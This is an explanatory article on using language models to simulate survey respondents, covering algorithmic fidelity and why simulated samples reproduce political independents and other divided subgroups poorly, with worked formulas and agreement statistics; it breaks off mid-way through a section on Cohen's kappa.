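# Subgroup accuracy in simulated surveys: why language models reproduce political independents and other small or mixed groups poorly

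## What is a simulated survey sample, and when is it faithful to a subgroup?

A simulated survey sample is a set of survey answers that come from a language model instead of people. A language model is a program that, after training on a very large body of text, assigns probabilities to the words that could come next in a passage. To build a simulated sample, a researcher gives the model a description of a person and a survey question, records the output as that person's answer, and repeats this for hundreds or thousands of other descriptions. Researchers also call this a silicon sample or a synthetic sample.

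Simulated samples are attractive mostly because they cost less. Between 0.5 and 2 percent of Americans respond when a pollster calls or texts, according to *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026), a report for the survey company Verasight. Polling companies have therefore begun to test and sell simulated answers. Starting in fall 2025, Gallup interviewed about 1,000 members of its US panel in depth and built a digital twin of each, which is a simulated respondent based on one real person's earlier answers or other records. Gallup will not use simulated answers for its published population estimates, according to *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses* (Marlar and Ritter). YouGov already sells answers from digital twins of its panel members, together with quick surveys of real people to check them.

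A survey's overall result is the share of all respondents who chose each answer. A subgroup is a set of respondents who share a trait or a combination of traits, such as women, voters under 30, or Black Republicans. Subgroup fidelity is how closely the simulated answers for one such group match the answers of its real members. It can be poor even when the simulated overall result is accurate. The first published case of this concerned pure independents, people who name no party and, when asked again, say they lean to neither. It came from a comparison of simulated answers with the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of US voters.

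### One simulated respondent, step by step

*Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) made that comparison and introduced the procedure under the name silicon sampling. It compared GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, with human data from the 2012, 2016 and 2020 ANES surveys.

Argyle and colleagues took up to ten answers from one real survey record: race or ethnicity, gender, age, party identification, position between liberal and conservative, interest in politics, church attendance, whether the person discusses politics with family and friends, feelings about the American flag, and state of residence. A template turned each answer into a short first-person statement, such as "Politically, I am a strong Republican", and joined the statements into a paragraph. It left out the statement for any question the person had skipped. They called the paragraph a backstory. The more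 general term is persona prompt, a text that tells the model which traits the simulated person has.

The researchers ended each backstory with an unfinished sentence, "In 2016, I voted for", and GPT-3 assigned a probability to every word that might come next. Because several words can point to the same candidate, they added up the probabilities of "Trump", "Donald", "Republican" and "conservative", and did the same for a list of words pointing to Clinton. They ignored all other words and rescaled the two sums to add up to 1. For example, if the Trump words had a total probability of 0.42 and the Clinton words 0.18, dividing both by 0.60 would give 0.70 and 0.30. The researchers would then record a vote for Trump, since 0.70 is above one half.

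Current studies follow the same procedure but vary the last step. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) compares two ways of recording an answer. In one, each simulated person picks a single option and the researcher counts the picks. In the other, each simulated person states a percentage for every option and the researcher averages the percentages. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reads the probabilities directly from the model, as Argyle and colleagues did, and averages them over personas made from real respondents. To simulate Moldova, for example, it samples people from the Moldovan part of an international values survey.

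Whether a simulated survey averages the model's probabilities or converts each one into a vote matters a great deal for groups whose members disagree. If the model gives each of 100 backstories a 0.55 probability of voting Republican, averaging makes the group 55 percent Republican, while counting every probability above one half as a Republican vote makes it 100 percent Republican. Argyle and colleagues averaged probabilities to estimate the overall vote share, and converted them into votes at the one-half cutoff to compare with each person's reported vote.

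### What the formula requires

The backstories come from a survey because the text on which a language model trains does not come from a cross-section of the population. Write B for a backstory and V for a vote. In principle GPT-3 contains some overall probability of a Republican vote, but that number reflects the mixture of people who write on the internet. Argyle and colleagues replaced this mixture with that of a nationally representative survey:

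P(V) = Σ P(V | B) · P(B), summed over all backstories B

Here P(V | B) is the probability of the vote given the backstory, which the model supplies, and P(B) is how common that backstory is in the population, which the ANES supplies. With n survey records in hand, the sum becomes a plain average:

P(V) ≈ [P(V | B₁) + P(V | B₂) + … + P(V | Bₙ)] / n

The survey corrects who is in the sample but not what the model predicts for each person, so any error in P(V | B) carries over into the result. The formula for a subgroup is the same, except that it averages only over the backstories of that group's members. Suppose the model is right about everyone except a group that makes up a tenth of the population, where it overstates the Republican vote by 20 points. The overall result is then off by 2 points, which few readers of a poll would notice, but the group's own result is off by 20.

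Simulating more respondents cannot fix this. Verasight built a pipeline that sampled its simulated people from US Census microdata and added political attitudes estimated from real interviews. When Morris and colleagues increased the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000, the average error on the overall results fell from 6.8 to 6.7 points. A tenfold increase in a real random sample would have cut its sampling error by about two thirds.

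Argyle and colleagues call the property that the formula needs "algorithmic fidelity", and define it as the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances within a model mirror those within a range of human subpopulations. The definition rests on their proposal that a model holds many different distributions of opinion, some of them opposed to one another, and that a suitable backstory selects the one belonging to a given kind of person. Most discussions of bias instead treat it as a single slant of the whole model.

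"Out of One, Many" (Argyle et al., 2023) sets four criteria for algorithmic fidelity. People should be unable to tell the generated text from human text, and they should be able to infer the simulated person's traits from the answers. The answers should follow naturally from the backstory, and the relationships between traits, opinions and behavior should match those in human data. The paper sets no numerical threshold for any criterion and instead calls for repeated support across many data sources, measures and groups. This leaves much room for judgment about when a model has failed a particular group.

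### Three things a simulated sample can get right

Argyle and colleagues also wrote that algorithmic fidelity does not imply an ability to simulate a specific individual. Yet their vote statistics compared each simulated vote with the vote of the person whose record supplied the backstory. The poor result for pure independents comes from this person-by-person comparison, so it is not a finding about how the group as a whole voted.

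A simulated sample can be judged on whether each simulated respondent gives the same answer as the real person it represents. The usual measure is proportion agreement, the share of cases in which the two answers match. A sample can also be judged on whether the group's distribution of answers is right, regardless of which member gave which answer. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) measures the error for one group and one question as half the sum of the absolute differences between simulated and real shares. If a group really splits 60 to 40 and the simulated group splits 80 to 20, the error is 0.20, the fraction of simulated members who would have to change their answer to match the real split. The benchmark then averages over questions and groups, so the overall score can be good even if one group is simulated badly.

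The remaining target is the difference between groups, such as the number of points separating Democrats from Republicans on a policy. Many people who commission surveys care more about this gap than about either group's exact share. It is a simple case of joint structure, the relationships across questions and respondents, which *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) treats as separate from individual and aggregate accuracy.

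An invented example shows how much the targets can differ. Groups A and B have 100 members each, and 60 people in A and 40 in B answer yes to a question. Group membership is the only information in the persona prompt that helps predict the answer.

| Sample | Individual answers matched | Yes in A | Yes in B | Difference between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | n/a | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
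| Every member gets the group's majority answer | 60% | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| Answers drawn at random in the right proportions | 52% on average | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Answers drawn at random, 20 points too many yes | 52% on average | 80% | 60% | 20 points |

The sample that gives everyone their group's majority answer matches the most individuals, 60 percent, which is the highest rate possible from the group label alone. But it makes two divided groups look unanimous and the difference between them five times too large. Random answers in the right proportions match fewer people but reproduce the split in both groups exactly. The sample in the last row gets the difference between the groups exactly right, although it is off by 20 points on each group.

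Something similar happens with real data. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, had three models use six traits to predict the answers of 340 people in the 2022 General Social Survey, another long-running US survey. On whether vaccines are safe, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest individual agreement of the three, using a score that corrects for chance and gives partial credit for near misses. It scored about as well as a conventional statistical model using the same traits. But its distribution of answers was far off. It predicted that 34 percent of respondents would disagree that vaccines are safe, when only 4 percent did. It ranked people sensibly from trusting to sceptical but placed too many at the sceptical end.

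Huang and Lee also found that improving a simulation on one target can make it worse on another. When they rewrote the prompt as a formal survey record, the same model's agreement score rose on a question about confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety, but its distribution of answers moved further from the real one. The shift was small, and for the other two models the rewrite brought the distribution closer. A researcher who tuned the prompt only for individual agreement would have missed the first model's shift. The study covers two questions and one modest sample, so it shows that this conflict can occur but gives little evidence of how often.

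Recent tests give mixed results on whether simulated samples exaggerate or understate differences between groups. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), written for the Pew Research Center, reported that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic subgroups. The Verasight pipeline, however, made Democrats and Republicans too similar by pulling both towards an even split.

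### Asking for the percentages directly

A researcher who needs only a group's distribution can ask a model for it directly instead of simulating the group's members. In this method, called direct estimation, the prompt describes a population, such as a country or a subgroup, gives the question and its answer options, and asks the model to estimate the percentage choosing each option. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) used direct estimation with sixteen models and requested separate estimates for twenty subgroups of a weekly US poll, defined by demographic traits, 2024 vote, ideology and party.

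In terms of the formula, the model supplies the group's whole distribution in one step under direct estimation. This saves thousands of queries, but the procedure no longer uses survey records to determine how common each backstory is, so the model has to get right both who belongs to the group and how each kind of member answers. Because the method produces no individual answers, a researcher cannot check it against individuals or break the results down later by a trait the prompt left out.

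Bang and colleagues found that simulating a panel of sixteen individual personas was not consistently more accurate than asking the model directly for the share of people giving each answer. Sixteen is a small panel, so the result does not settle how direct estimation compares with simulating thousands of backstories from a survey like the ANES. Direct estimation also needs a reasonably capable model. The three smallest models in the study were poor at stating calibrated percentages, so for those the researchers went back to prompting the model as one respondent and reading off its probabilities.

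The two approaches can be combined. In one version of the Verasight pipeline, Morris and colleagues had the model estimate the national percentages directly, then shifted every simulated person's probabilities by the same amount on a log-odds scale until the overall result lay halfway between the two estimates. This helped most on hard questions about recent events. The shift corrects the overall result but leaves the differences in log-odds between simulated people unchanged.

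## What did the first studies find for political independents?

In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle and colleagues compared GPT-3's simulated votes with real ones from three presidential elections and found a poor match for pure independents. Backstories for 2020 had up to eight traits instead of ten, because the ANES data then available lacked state of residence and feelings about the flag. GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so they named Donald Trump and Joe Biden as the candidates in the 2020 prompts before asking for the vote.

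### Votes in three elections

Averaged over all respondents, GPT-3's probability of a Republican vote was 0.391 in 2012, compared with 0.404 among the ANES respondents. It was 0.432 compared with 0.477 in 2016, and 0.472 compared with 0.412 in 2020. The researchers called these differences relatively small, but the 2020 difference is large by the standards of election polling. GPT-3's average implies a Biden lead of about 6 points among these respondents, when the actual lead was about 18.

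For the person-by-person comparison, with votes cut at 0.50, they reported proportion agreement and the tetrachoric correlation. The latter treats each vote as reflecting a hidden, continuous leaning towards one party, and estimates how closely the simulated and real leanings are related. A 1 means a perfect match and a 0 no relationship.

| Group | Agreement, 2012 | Agreement, 2016 | Agreement, 2020 | Correlation, 2012 | Correlation, 2016 | Correlation, 2020 |
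|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sample | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Strong partisans | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Leaners | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Weak partisans | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Moderates | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Pure independents | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.02 |

GPT-3 matched the two-party votes of pure independents only a little more often than a coin flip would. In 2020 its predictions carried almost no information about how they had voted, although its agreement for the whole sample was the highest of the three years. Pure independents also ranked last every year on two other measures of agreement, Cohen's kappa and the intraclass correlation, tied with liberals in 2016.

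Leaners are people who first call themselves independent but, when asked again, say they lean toward one party. GPT-3 matched their votes better than those of weak partisans in all three years, by 11, 13 and 7 points of agreement. So the word "independent" in a backstory did not by itself make GPT-3's predictions inaccurate.

The example backstories in Argyle, Busby and colleagues' *Supplementary Materials* help to explain this. The model gave a moderate 45-year-old Texan, described as "an independent who leans Republican", a 75 percent probability of voting for Trump in 2016. It gave a slightly conservative 26-year-old from Arkansas, a weak Republican, 77 percent. The model seems to have treated leaning toward a party as nearly equivalent to weak party membership. None of the six examples is a pure independent, whose backstory would have read "Politically, I am an independent" without indicating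 a lean toward either party.

That matters because party was the most useful trait in the backstory. For the 2016 data, the researchers removed traits one or two at a time and also tried backstories with a single trait. GPT-3 could predict votes from either party or ideology, but party worked better. No single trait accounted for all of the accuracy. They ran these tests on the whole sample, so the results do not show how well the other traits worked for pure independents.

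### Was it the only exception?

Argyle and colleagues describe pure independents as the only deviation from a pattern of high agreement, but agreement was also below average for weak partisans, moderates and people with no interest in politics. Agreement falls as the political content of the backstory gets weaker, then drops sharply for people who name no party. The next-worst group in the full tables, which also break the sample down by race, age, religion and state, scored 15 points higher than pure independents in 2012, 12 points higher in 2016 and 24 points higher in 2020. The tables don't include group sizes or margins of error, so it is unclear how much of the fall for pure independents from 0.62 in 2016 to 0.53 in 2020 is due to chance.

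Citing earlier political science, the researchers write that pure independents should be especially hard to predict because they are the most conflicted about the two parties, the least likely to vote, and the least knowledgeable about politics and interested in it.

They did not test this explanation, and their figures support it only in part. People with no interest in politics, whatever their party, had agreement of 0.74, 0.75 and 0.81 in the three years, well above pure independents, so low interest alone cannot account for most of the drop. Low turnout cannot lower agreement directly either, because the comparison covers only people who reported voting for one of the two main candidates. Inner conflict over the parties remains plausible. To test it, a researcher would need to know how well another method, such as a conventional statistical model, could predict the same people's votes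 from the same traits. If that method also did little better than chance, the low agreement would be due to a lack of information in the traits rather than to GPT-3.

### Guessing a writer's party from four words

Another study in the same paper used human judges. In an earlier survey, people had listed four words describing Republicans and four describing Democrats. The researchers gave GPT-3 the traits of 2,107 of these people and had it write lists of the same kind. They hired 2,873 people online to read 7,675 lists, some by humans and some by GPT-3, and guess whether each writer was a Republican, a Democrat or an independent. The judges did not know which lists GPT-3 had written.

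Random guessing would be right a third of the time. The judges were right for 59.5 percent of human lists and 52.2 percent of GPT-3 lists. Argyle and colleagues estimated these percentages from a regression with the writer's traits held fixed and the party set to Democrat. In the same regression, the coefficient for independent writers is −0.285 (standard error 0.014), so judges guessed correctly 28.5 points less often for an independent than for a Democrat with the same other traits. The coefficient for Republicans is only −0.097. Subtracting 28.5 points leaves about 31 percent for human lists and 24 percent for GPT-3 lists, so the judges did no better than chance with independents.

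The coefficient pools lists written by people with lists written by GPT-3, so it cannot show that GPT-3 was worse at writing as an independent. It does show that independents were hard to recognise from a few words. The task itself probably contributed, because each list described only one party, and an independent's harsh words about Democrats can look just like a Republican's.

The independents in this study may also be a different group from those in the vote study. The backstories in both studies distinguished seven levels of partisanship, but the regression in this one used three categories, and the researchers do not say where they put leaners. If leaners counted as independents, the coefficient describes a mixture of pure independents and people who vote much like partisans.

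### GPT-3.5 with group-level traits

Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Random Silicon Sampling*, tried the vote question on GPT-3.5, a later OpenAI model, with less information about the respondents. The original procedure requires a full record for each person, which researchers usually lack before running a survey. Sun and colleagues instead drew each simulated person's race, gender, age and five other traits separately, using only the share of people with each trait in the 2020 ANES. This breaks the links between traits, so a simulated strong Republican could be extremely liberal.

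The overall result was still close. Over ten runs of 5,441 simulated people, Biden received 57.4 percent of the vote on average, against about 59 percent among the real respondents. A rerun with GPT-4 gave nearly the same result. The simulated and real figures both describe the people who answered the ANES, not the whole country, where Biden's lead was much smaller. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025), which reuses the procedure on the same survey, explicitly warns that this is true of its own unweighted data.

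Sun and colleagues simulated 23 subgroups separately, using the trait distributions of each group's members. Simulated Democrats voted for Biden 99.96 percent of the time and simulated Republicans voted for Trump 99.22 percent of the time, both more extreme than the real groups' figures. The match was worst for independents.

Sun and colleagues had GPT-3.5 generate answers with the usual randomness and counted them, so a one-half cutoff did not cause this near-unanimity. The model almost never answered "Trump" for a simulated Democrat. The researchers suspect that it relies heavily on party when it generates a vote, which fits the earlier finding that party was the most useful trait for GPT-3.

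Sun and colleagues also repeat the explanation that independents are hard to predict, but it fits their result less well than it fits the GPT-3 study. Argyle and colleagues compared the model's answers with individual votes, which can be unpredictable for any method. Sun and colleagues compared the group's split between the two candidates, which a model could reproduce by answering at random in the right proportions. Errors in the split are therefore more likely to come from the model, or from the traits the researchers gave it, than from the voters' unpredictability.

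Sun and colleagues do not state which party group the leaners joined, but their published numbers make it fairly clear. The percentages for independents on a question about the economy correspond exactly to 650 people, about 12 percent of the sample. The test statistics for the same question imply roughly 2,400 Democrats and 2,200 Republicans. These three groups account for nearly all 5,441 respondents, so leaners cannot be a separate group. The independents are therefore pure independents, as in the GPT-3 vote study, and the Democrats and Republicans include leaners. This makes the near-unanimous simulated votes more striking, because the party groups include weak partisans and leaners as well as loyal supporters.

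### Ten issue questions

Sun and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 ten questions on subjects such as guns, climate change and same-sex marriage. They measured the error for each group with the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

KL = Σ p · ln(p / q), summed over the answer options

Here p is the share of real group members who chose an option and q is the simulated share. On whether the government should make it harder to buy a gun, real independents split 46.8 percent for harder, 8.1 percent for easier and 45.2 percent for no change. The simulated independents split 6.5, 0.16 and 93.3 percent. The three terms of the KL divergence are 0.92, 0.32 and −0.33, which add up to 0.91. The few people who want easier rules add a lot to the total because the simulation contains almost none of them, and KL divergence penalises such omissions heavily.

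Averaged over the ten questions, the divergence was 0.63 for Black respondents, 0.58 for independents and 0.55 for Democrats. It was 0.39 for moderates, 0.26 for Republicans and 0.25 for White respondents. GPT-3.5 simulated the first three groups especially badly, and it did worse on Black respondents than on independents.

The average hides large differences between questions, as the independents' results show:

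| Question | Commonest simulated answer | Simulated independents | Real independents | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of the economy | Neither good nor bad | 93% | 39% | 1.19 |
| Man works, woman keeps the home | Makes no difference | 99% | 67% | 1.15 |
| Rules for buying guns | Keep the same | 93% | 45% | 0.91 |
| Growing racial diversity | Makes the country better | 87% | 45% | 0.56 |
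| Effect of climate change on weather | A moderate amount | 64% | 31% | 0.53 |
| Same-sex couples | Should be allowed to marry | 93% | 71% | 0.43 |
| Reducing income differences | Neither favor nor oppose | 79% | 41% | 0.34 |
| Opioid addiction | Government should do more | 89% | 60% | 0.34 |
| Admitting refugees | Neither favor nor oppose | 64% | 44% | 0.28 |
| Spending on health insurance | Increase | 51% | 53% | 0.07 |

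Independents had the highest divergence of all 23 groups on the economy, gender roles, guns and income differences, but were among the five closest matches on health insurance.

For six of the ten questions, the most common simulated answer was a neutral, middle or no-change option. Real independents chose those options too, but many held definite views on one side or the other. On the economy, 45 percent of real independents chose "bad" or "very bad", compared with 5 percent of simulated ones.

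The simulation erred differently for Black respondents, overstating their support for racial diversity and same-sex marriage. Among simulated Black respondents, 98 percent said racial diversity makes the country better, against 54 percent of real ones. Same-sex marriage had the support of 70 percent of real White respondents and 57 percent of real Black respondents, but 77 and 96 percent of simulated ones. A researcher relying on the simulation would have wrongly concluded that Black people were more supportive than White people.

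Sun and colleagues attribute such answers to OpenAI's training of GPT-3.5 to avoid harmful output. They think this training pushes the model towards inoffensive answers on sensitive subjects, and more strongly for some groups than for others. That is a reasonable guess for questions on race and marriage, although they did not test it against a version of the model without the training. It explains the simulated independents' answers less well. On guns, 79 percent of simulated Democrats wanted stricter rules, while 93 percent of simulated independents wanted no change. A general preference for inoffensive answers would not by itself separate the two groups so much, so the model must also be responding to the word "independent".

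Later work has found similar problems in newer models. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *Structural Consistency of Silicon Samples Generated by Large Language Models*, put questions about abortion and unauthorized immigration from the 2020 ANES to GPT-4 and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. The models' accuracy was not consistent across levels of demographic detail, and they under-represented minority opinions. But independents do not always have the largest errors. In the test by Morris and colleagues, the average error was 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, compared with 6.6 for the overall result. Their pipeline pulled results towards an even split, which probably causes the least error in a group that is already divided.

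## Who are political independents, and how far can their votes be predicted?

GPT-3 matches pure independents poorly. How much of that is due to the model depends on who these people are and how well the best possible method would score.

### Two questions and seven categories

American surveys usually sort people by party with two questions. Since 1952 the ANES has first asked whether people "usually" think of themselves as a Republican, a Democrat, an independent, "or what". Those who name a party then say whether their attachment is strong or not very strong. Everyone else is asked, "Do you think of yourself as closer to the Republican or Democratic party?" The wording here is from DeBell, Krosnick and colleagues (2009), *Clarification of "apolitical" codes in the party identification summary variable*, a memo for users of the data.

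Together the answers place each person on a seven-point scale: strong Democrat, weak Democrat, independent closer to the Democrats, pure independent, independent closer to the Republicans, weak Republican and strong Republican. The middle category leaves out some people with no party, because the ANES codes 1 to 2 percent of respondents in most years as "apolitical". These are mostly people who express no preference and show little interest in politics, though the exact rule has changed many times.

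### How many there are

A record 45 percent of US adults called themselves independents in 2025, according to Gallup's *New High of 45% in U.S. Identify as Political Independents*. A CNN poll conducted by SSRS in May 2026 put the figure at 47 percent. Most independents lean toward a party when asked. Pew Research Center's *Party Affiliation Fact Sheet (NPORS)*, based on a survey of 5,511 adults in the first half of 2026, shows nearly the same breakdown as Gallup. The American National Election Studies (ANES) found fewer leaners in 2024 and fewer pure independents, who lean toward neither party, according to *More voters say they’re independent*, an article from the Baltimore radio station WCBM. The article reports that the ANES share of pure independents was the smallest in more than 70 years.

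| Survey | All independents | Leaners | Pure independents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | 45% | 35% | 10% |
| Pew Research Center, 2026 | 44% | 34% | 10%, including refusals |
| ANES, 2024 | 34% | 28% | 7% |

In the Cooperative Election Study, another large academic survey, the share of respondents who reject both parties is much higher. It rose from just over 10 percent to about 20 percent in two decades, according to YouGov, which conducts the interviews online.

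Part of the disagreement probably comes from the questions. The ANES asks how people usually think of themselves, while Gallup's *Quarterly Party Affiliation* (2025) asks about party "as of today", which invites a more temporary answer. The follow-up questions in both surveys don't mention "neither" as a possible reply. When a pollster mentions it, many more people choose it. Verasight's *Many independents don't feel at home in either party* (2026) reported that 43 percent of 693 independents said their opinions were closer to neither party, while only about 22 percent of independents in Gallup's data decline to lean. The comparison is loose because Verasight asked about opinions rather than party.

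The persona description "independent, leans to neither party" fits 7 percent of Americans according to one survey and about 20 percent according to another. A researcher who builds backstories from one survey and checks the model's answers against another may therefore be comparing two different groups, in which case the language model is not responsible for some of the mismatch.

### Leaners vote like partisans

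*The American Voter* (1960), the book that established this way of measuring partisanship, mostly treated independents as a single group. In *The Myth of the Independent Voter* (1992), Bruce Keith and colleagues argued instead that independents who lean toward a party behave like partisans who prefer not to use the party label. David Magleby and colleagues again found in 2011 that pure independents were the distinctive group. In *Independent Politics* (2016), Samara Klar and Yanna Krupnikov argued that many people call themselves independent, whatever their preferences, because they think a party label makes a bad impression.

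Recent elections fit this account. In 2020, 94 percent of independents who leaned Democratic voted for Biden and 93 percent of those who leaned Republican voted for Trump, according to YouGov. Weak partisans were less loyal that year, with 89 percent of weak Democrats voting for Biden and 87 percent of weak Republicans voting for Trump. This is consistent with GPT-3 matching leaners better than weak partisans in 2020. The pattern is less clear in 2016, when 75 percent of Democratic leaners and 85 percent of Republican leaners voted for their party's candidate, compared with 84 percent of weak partisans in both parties. Votes for minor candidates, which Argyle and colleagues left out, may explain part of that.

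By YouGov's count, pure independents voted 53 percent for Trump, 39 percent for Biden and 7 percent for others in 2020. In 2016 they voted 54 percent for Trump, 24 percent for Clinton and 22 percent for other candidates. McWagner and Much's *Misidentified Independents* summarises earlier research, which found that pure independents vote less, are more moderate, are more inclined to prefer incumbents and have friends with more varied politics. The paper also points out that people who say "independent" only once look moderate and disengaged too, if a researcher ignores the follow-up question, which shows that many of them are partisans in practice. The same might be true of some pure independents.

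### Partisans among the pure independents

To find them, McWagner and Much used "feeling thermometers", survey questions that ask people to rate how warmly they feel toward each party. People rate the parties one at a time, so nobody has to choose between them. The researchers then subtracted one rating from the other to see which party each person rated higher.

More than half of pure independents felt warmer toward one party in each of three surveys. They made up about 52 percent of the 925 pure independents in the 2020 ANES, about two thirds of the 681 in the researchers' own survey, and 72 percent of the 10,527 in America's Political Pulse. In the Pulse data, 37 percent rated one party more than 21 points above the other. The ANES has the most rigorous sampling of the three and the lowest share, so 72 percent is probably too high for the whole group. Until 2012, fewer than half of pure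 independents in the ANES felt warmer toward one party.

McWagner and Much found that most of these people also had a weak sense of belonging to the party they felt warmer toward, and that they chose candidates along distinctly partisan lines. The vote of a pure independent who rates Democrats at 60 and Republicans at 30 is probably not hard to predict if the prompt includes those ratings.

A CNN poll from August 2025 found similar variety among independents as a whole, leaners included. It sorted 1,006 independents by their ties to each party, their political engagement and other attitudes, according to ABC 17 News. SSRS, which ran the poll, described five types. About a quarter of independents were "Democratic Lookalikes", 83 percent of whom voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, and about 12 percent were "Republican Lookalikes", 92 percent of whom voted for Trump (IVN, 2025). Another quarter,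 the youngest type, were "The Checked Out". Independents are therefore a mixed group, with widely differing opinions that the label does not predict. They differ even on a simple ideological scale, where Gallup found that 47 percent called themselves moderate, 27 percent conservative and 24 percent liberal.

Independents also change sides more often. To Vima, a Greek newspaper, cites an analysis of American National Election Studies (ANES) data from 1972 to 2020 that found notable swings in their loyalty between elections. In Gallup's figures, which count leaners, Republicans were 4 points ahead of Democrats in the last quarter of 2024 and 8 points behind a year later. Gallup attributes such swings mainly to people with weak attachments, who side with the opposition when the president is unpopular. A lean recorded in one year can therefore be a poor guide to a vote in another. ANES now has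 a data set that follows the same respondents through the 2016, 2020 and 2024 elections, so researchers can study these changes person by person.

### The best possible score

Some votes are impossible to predict reliably from the traits in a persona prompt, and that limits the proportion agreement of any method, however good. Let x be the traits that the method sees, and let p(x) be the share of people with those traits who vote Republican. Suppose the method answers "Republican" for such a person with probability q. Its answer matches the real vote if both are Republican or both are Democratic, so on average

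agreement = q · p(x) + (1 − q) · (1 − p(x)) = (1 − p(x)) + q · (2p(x) − 1)

If p(x) is above one half, the term multiplied by q is positive, so the method does best by always answering "Republican", and it scores p(x). If p(x) is below one half, it does best by always answering "Democratic", and it scores 1 − p(x). The best score for people with traits x is therefore whichever of p(x) and 1 − p(x) is larger. For a whole group,

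ceiling = average of max(p(x), 1 − p(x)) over the group's members

A method that uses only x can beat this ceiling by luck in a small sample, but not on average. A simulator that gives each answer in the right proportion scores below it.

If a method knows only which group a person belongs to, its accuracy in predicting votes can be at most 0.55 for a group that votes 55 to 45 and 0.97 for a group that votes 97 to 3. Taken alone, GPT-3's scores of 0.97 for strong partisans and 0.53 to 0.62 for pure independents are consistent with it having predicted both groups as well as possible.

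But the backstories contained more than a party label, and extra traits can raise the ceiling. Suppose the 55 to 45 group consists of two halves, one voting 80 percent Republican and the other 30 percent. A method that can tell the halves apart can get 80 percent right in the first and 70 percent in the second, which raises the ceiling from 0.55 to 0.75. Extra information never lowers the ceiling, so a group's overall split gives only a minimum for it.

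The follow-up question about leaning is a real example. Among all independents in YouGov's 2020 figures, Trump had 52 percent and Biden 43 percent, which is about 55 to 45 between the two. Someone who knew only that a voter was independent could therefore be right about 55 percent of the time. In Pew's 2020 survey, 16 percent of adults leaned Democratic, 14 percent leaned Republican and 7 percent did neither. Predicting that each leaner votes for the party they lean to, and that every pure independent votes for Trump, gives

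(16 × 0.94 + 14 × 0.93 + 7 × 0.58) / 37 ≈ 0.87

The 0.58 is Trump's share of pure independents' votes for the two main candidates. The calculation is approximate because it combines two surveys and assumes that all three groups vote at the same rate. Still, asking one more question raises the achievable agreement by about 30 points.

### How much of the failure belongs to GPT-3?

The same vote figures provide a rough test of GPT-3. The simplest rule predicts that everyone who names or leans toward a party votes for it, and that all pure independents vote for the candidate most of them chose.

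| Group | Simple rule, 2020 (YouGov voters) | GPT-3, 2020 (ANES voters) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong partisans | 0.96 to 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Weak partisans | 0.87 to 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Leaners | 0.93 to 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Pure independents | 0.58 | 0.53 |

GPT-3 matched the rule's accuracy for strong partisans but fell about 4 to 7 points short for the other groups, even though its backstories included up to seven traits besides party. Among pure independents who voted for Trump or Clinton in 2016, the rule would have been right for 69 percent, compared with 62 percent for GPT-3. So GPT-3 seems to have missed some votes that could have been predicted. In 2020, it fell short by about as much for pure independents as for weak partisans and leaners, which suggests that its lower accuracy for pure independents comes mostly from how evenly they split their votes.

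One weakness of this comparison is that the two columns describe different samples, and Biden did much better among the ANES respondents than in the country. If the pure independents in the ANES split evenly, the simple rule would score only 0.50 for them and GPT-3 would be slightly ahead. The rule also benefits from hindsight, since a researcher simulating a future election would not know which candidate pure independents would favor.

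A stronger test would be to train a conventional statistical model on the same traits in ANES records and score it on pure independents whose votes it had not seen. If the model reached 0.70, the traits would hold information that GPT-3 failed to use. A score near 0.55 would be harder to interpret. The 2020 ANES has only 925 pure independents, and many of them did not vote, so a model might do badly because it had too few examples. The trained model's score is therefore only a lower bound on how accurately the traits can predict votes.

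The work on feeling thermometers suggests that some of these votes can be predicted from information the backstories left out. Suppose that the 52 percent of pure independents who feel warmer toward one party vote for it 85 percent of the time, an assumed rate a little below the loyalty of weak partisans, and that the other 48 percent split evenly. The accuracy ceiling would then be 0.52 × 0.85 + 0.48 × 0.50, or about 0.68, which GPT-3 could not have reached from party alone.

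To add the ratings to a persona prompt, however, researchers would first have to collect them from real people, and a rating of the two parties is already close to a statement of how someone will vote. McWagner and Much mention a similar circularity in earlier attempts to find hidden partisans, which often relied on the same opinions and choices that researchers wanted party identification to explain.

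## How do agreement statistics react to a group's make-up?

The best possible agreement depends on how evenly a group splits its vote, so the same agreement score can mean different things for different groups. The appendix to *Out of One, Many* gives four statistics for each group, and they sometimes differ sharply. In 2012, strong partisans and Black respondents both had a proportion agreement of 0.97, but Cohen's kappa was 0.93 for strong partisans and 0.31 for Black respondents.

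### Four statistics

All four statistics compare each person's real vote with their simulated vote. Here is an invented group of 200 voters, with numbers chosen to resemble GPT-3's results for pure independents in 2012.

| | Simulated Republican | Simulated Democratic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real Republican | 59 | 41 | 100 |
| Real Democratic | 41 | 59 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Proportion agreement is (59 + 59) / 200 = 0.59.

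Cohen's kappa adjusts this for chance. Suppose someone shuffled the simulated votes at random among the voters. Some would still match, and the expected share is the chance agreement:

Pe = (real Republican share × simulated Republican share) + (real Democratic share × simulated Democratic share)

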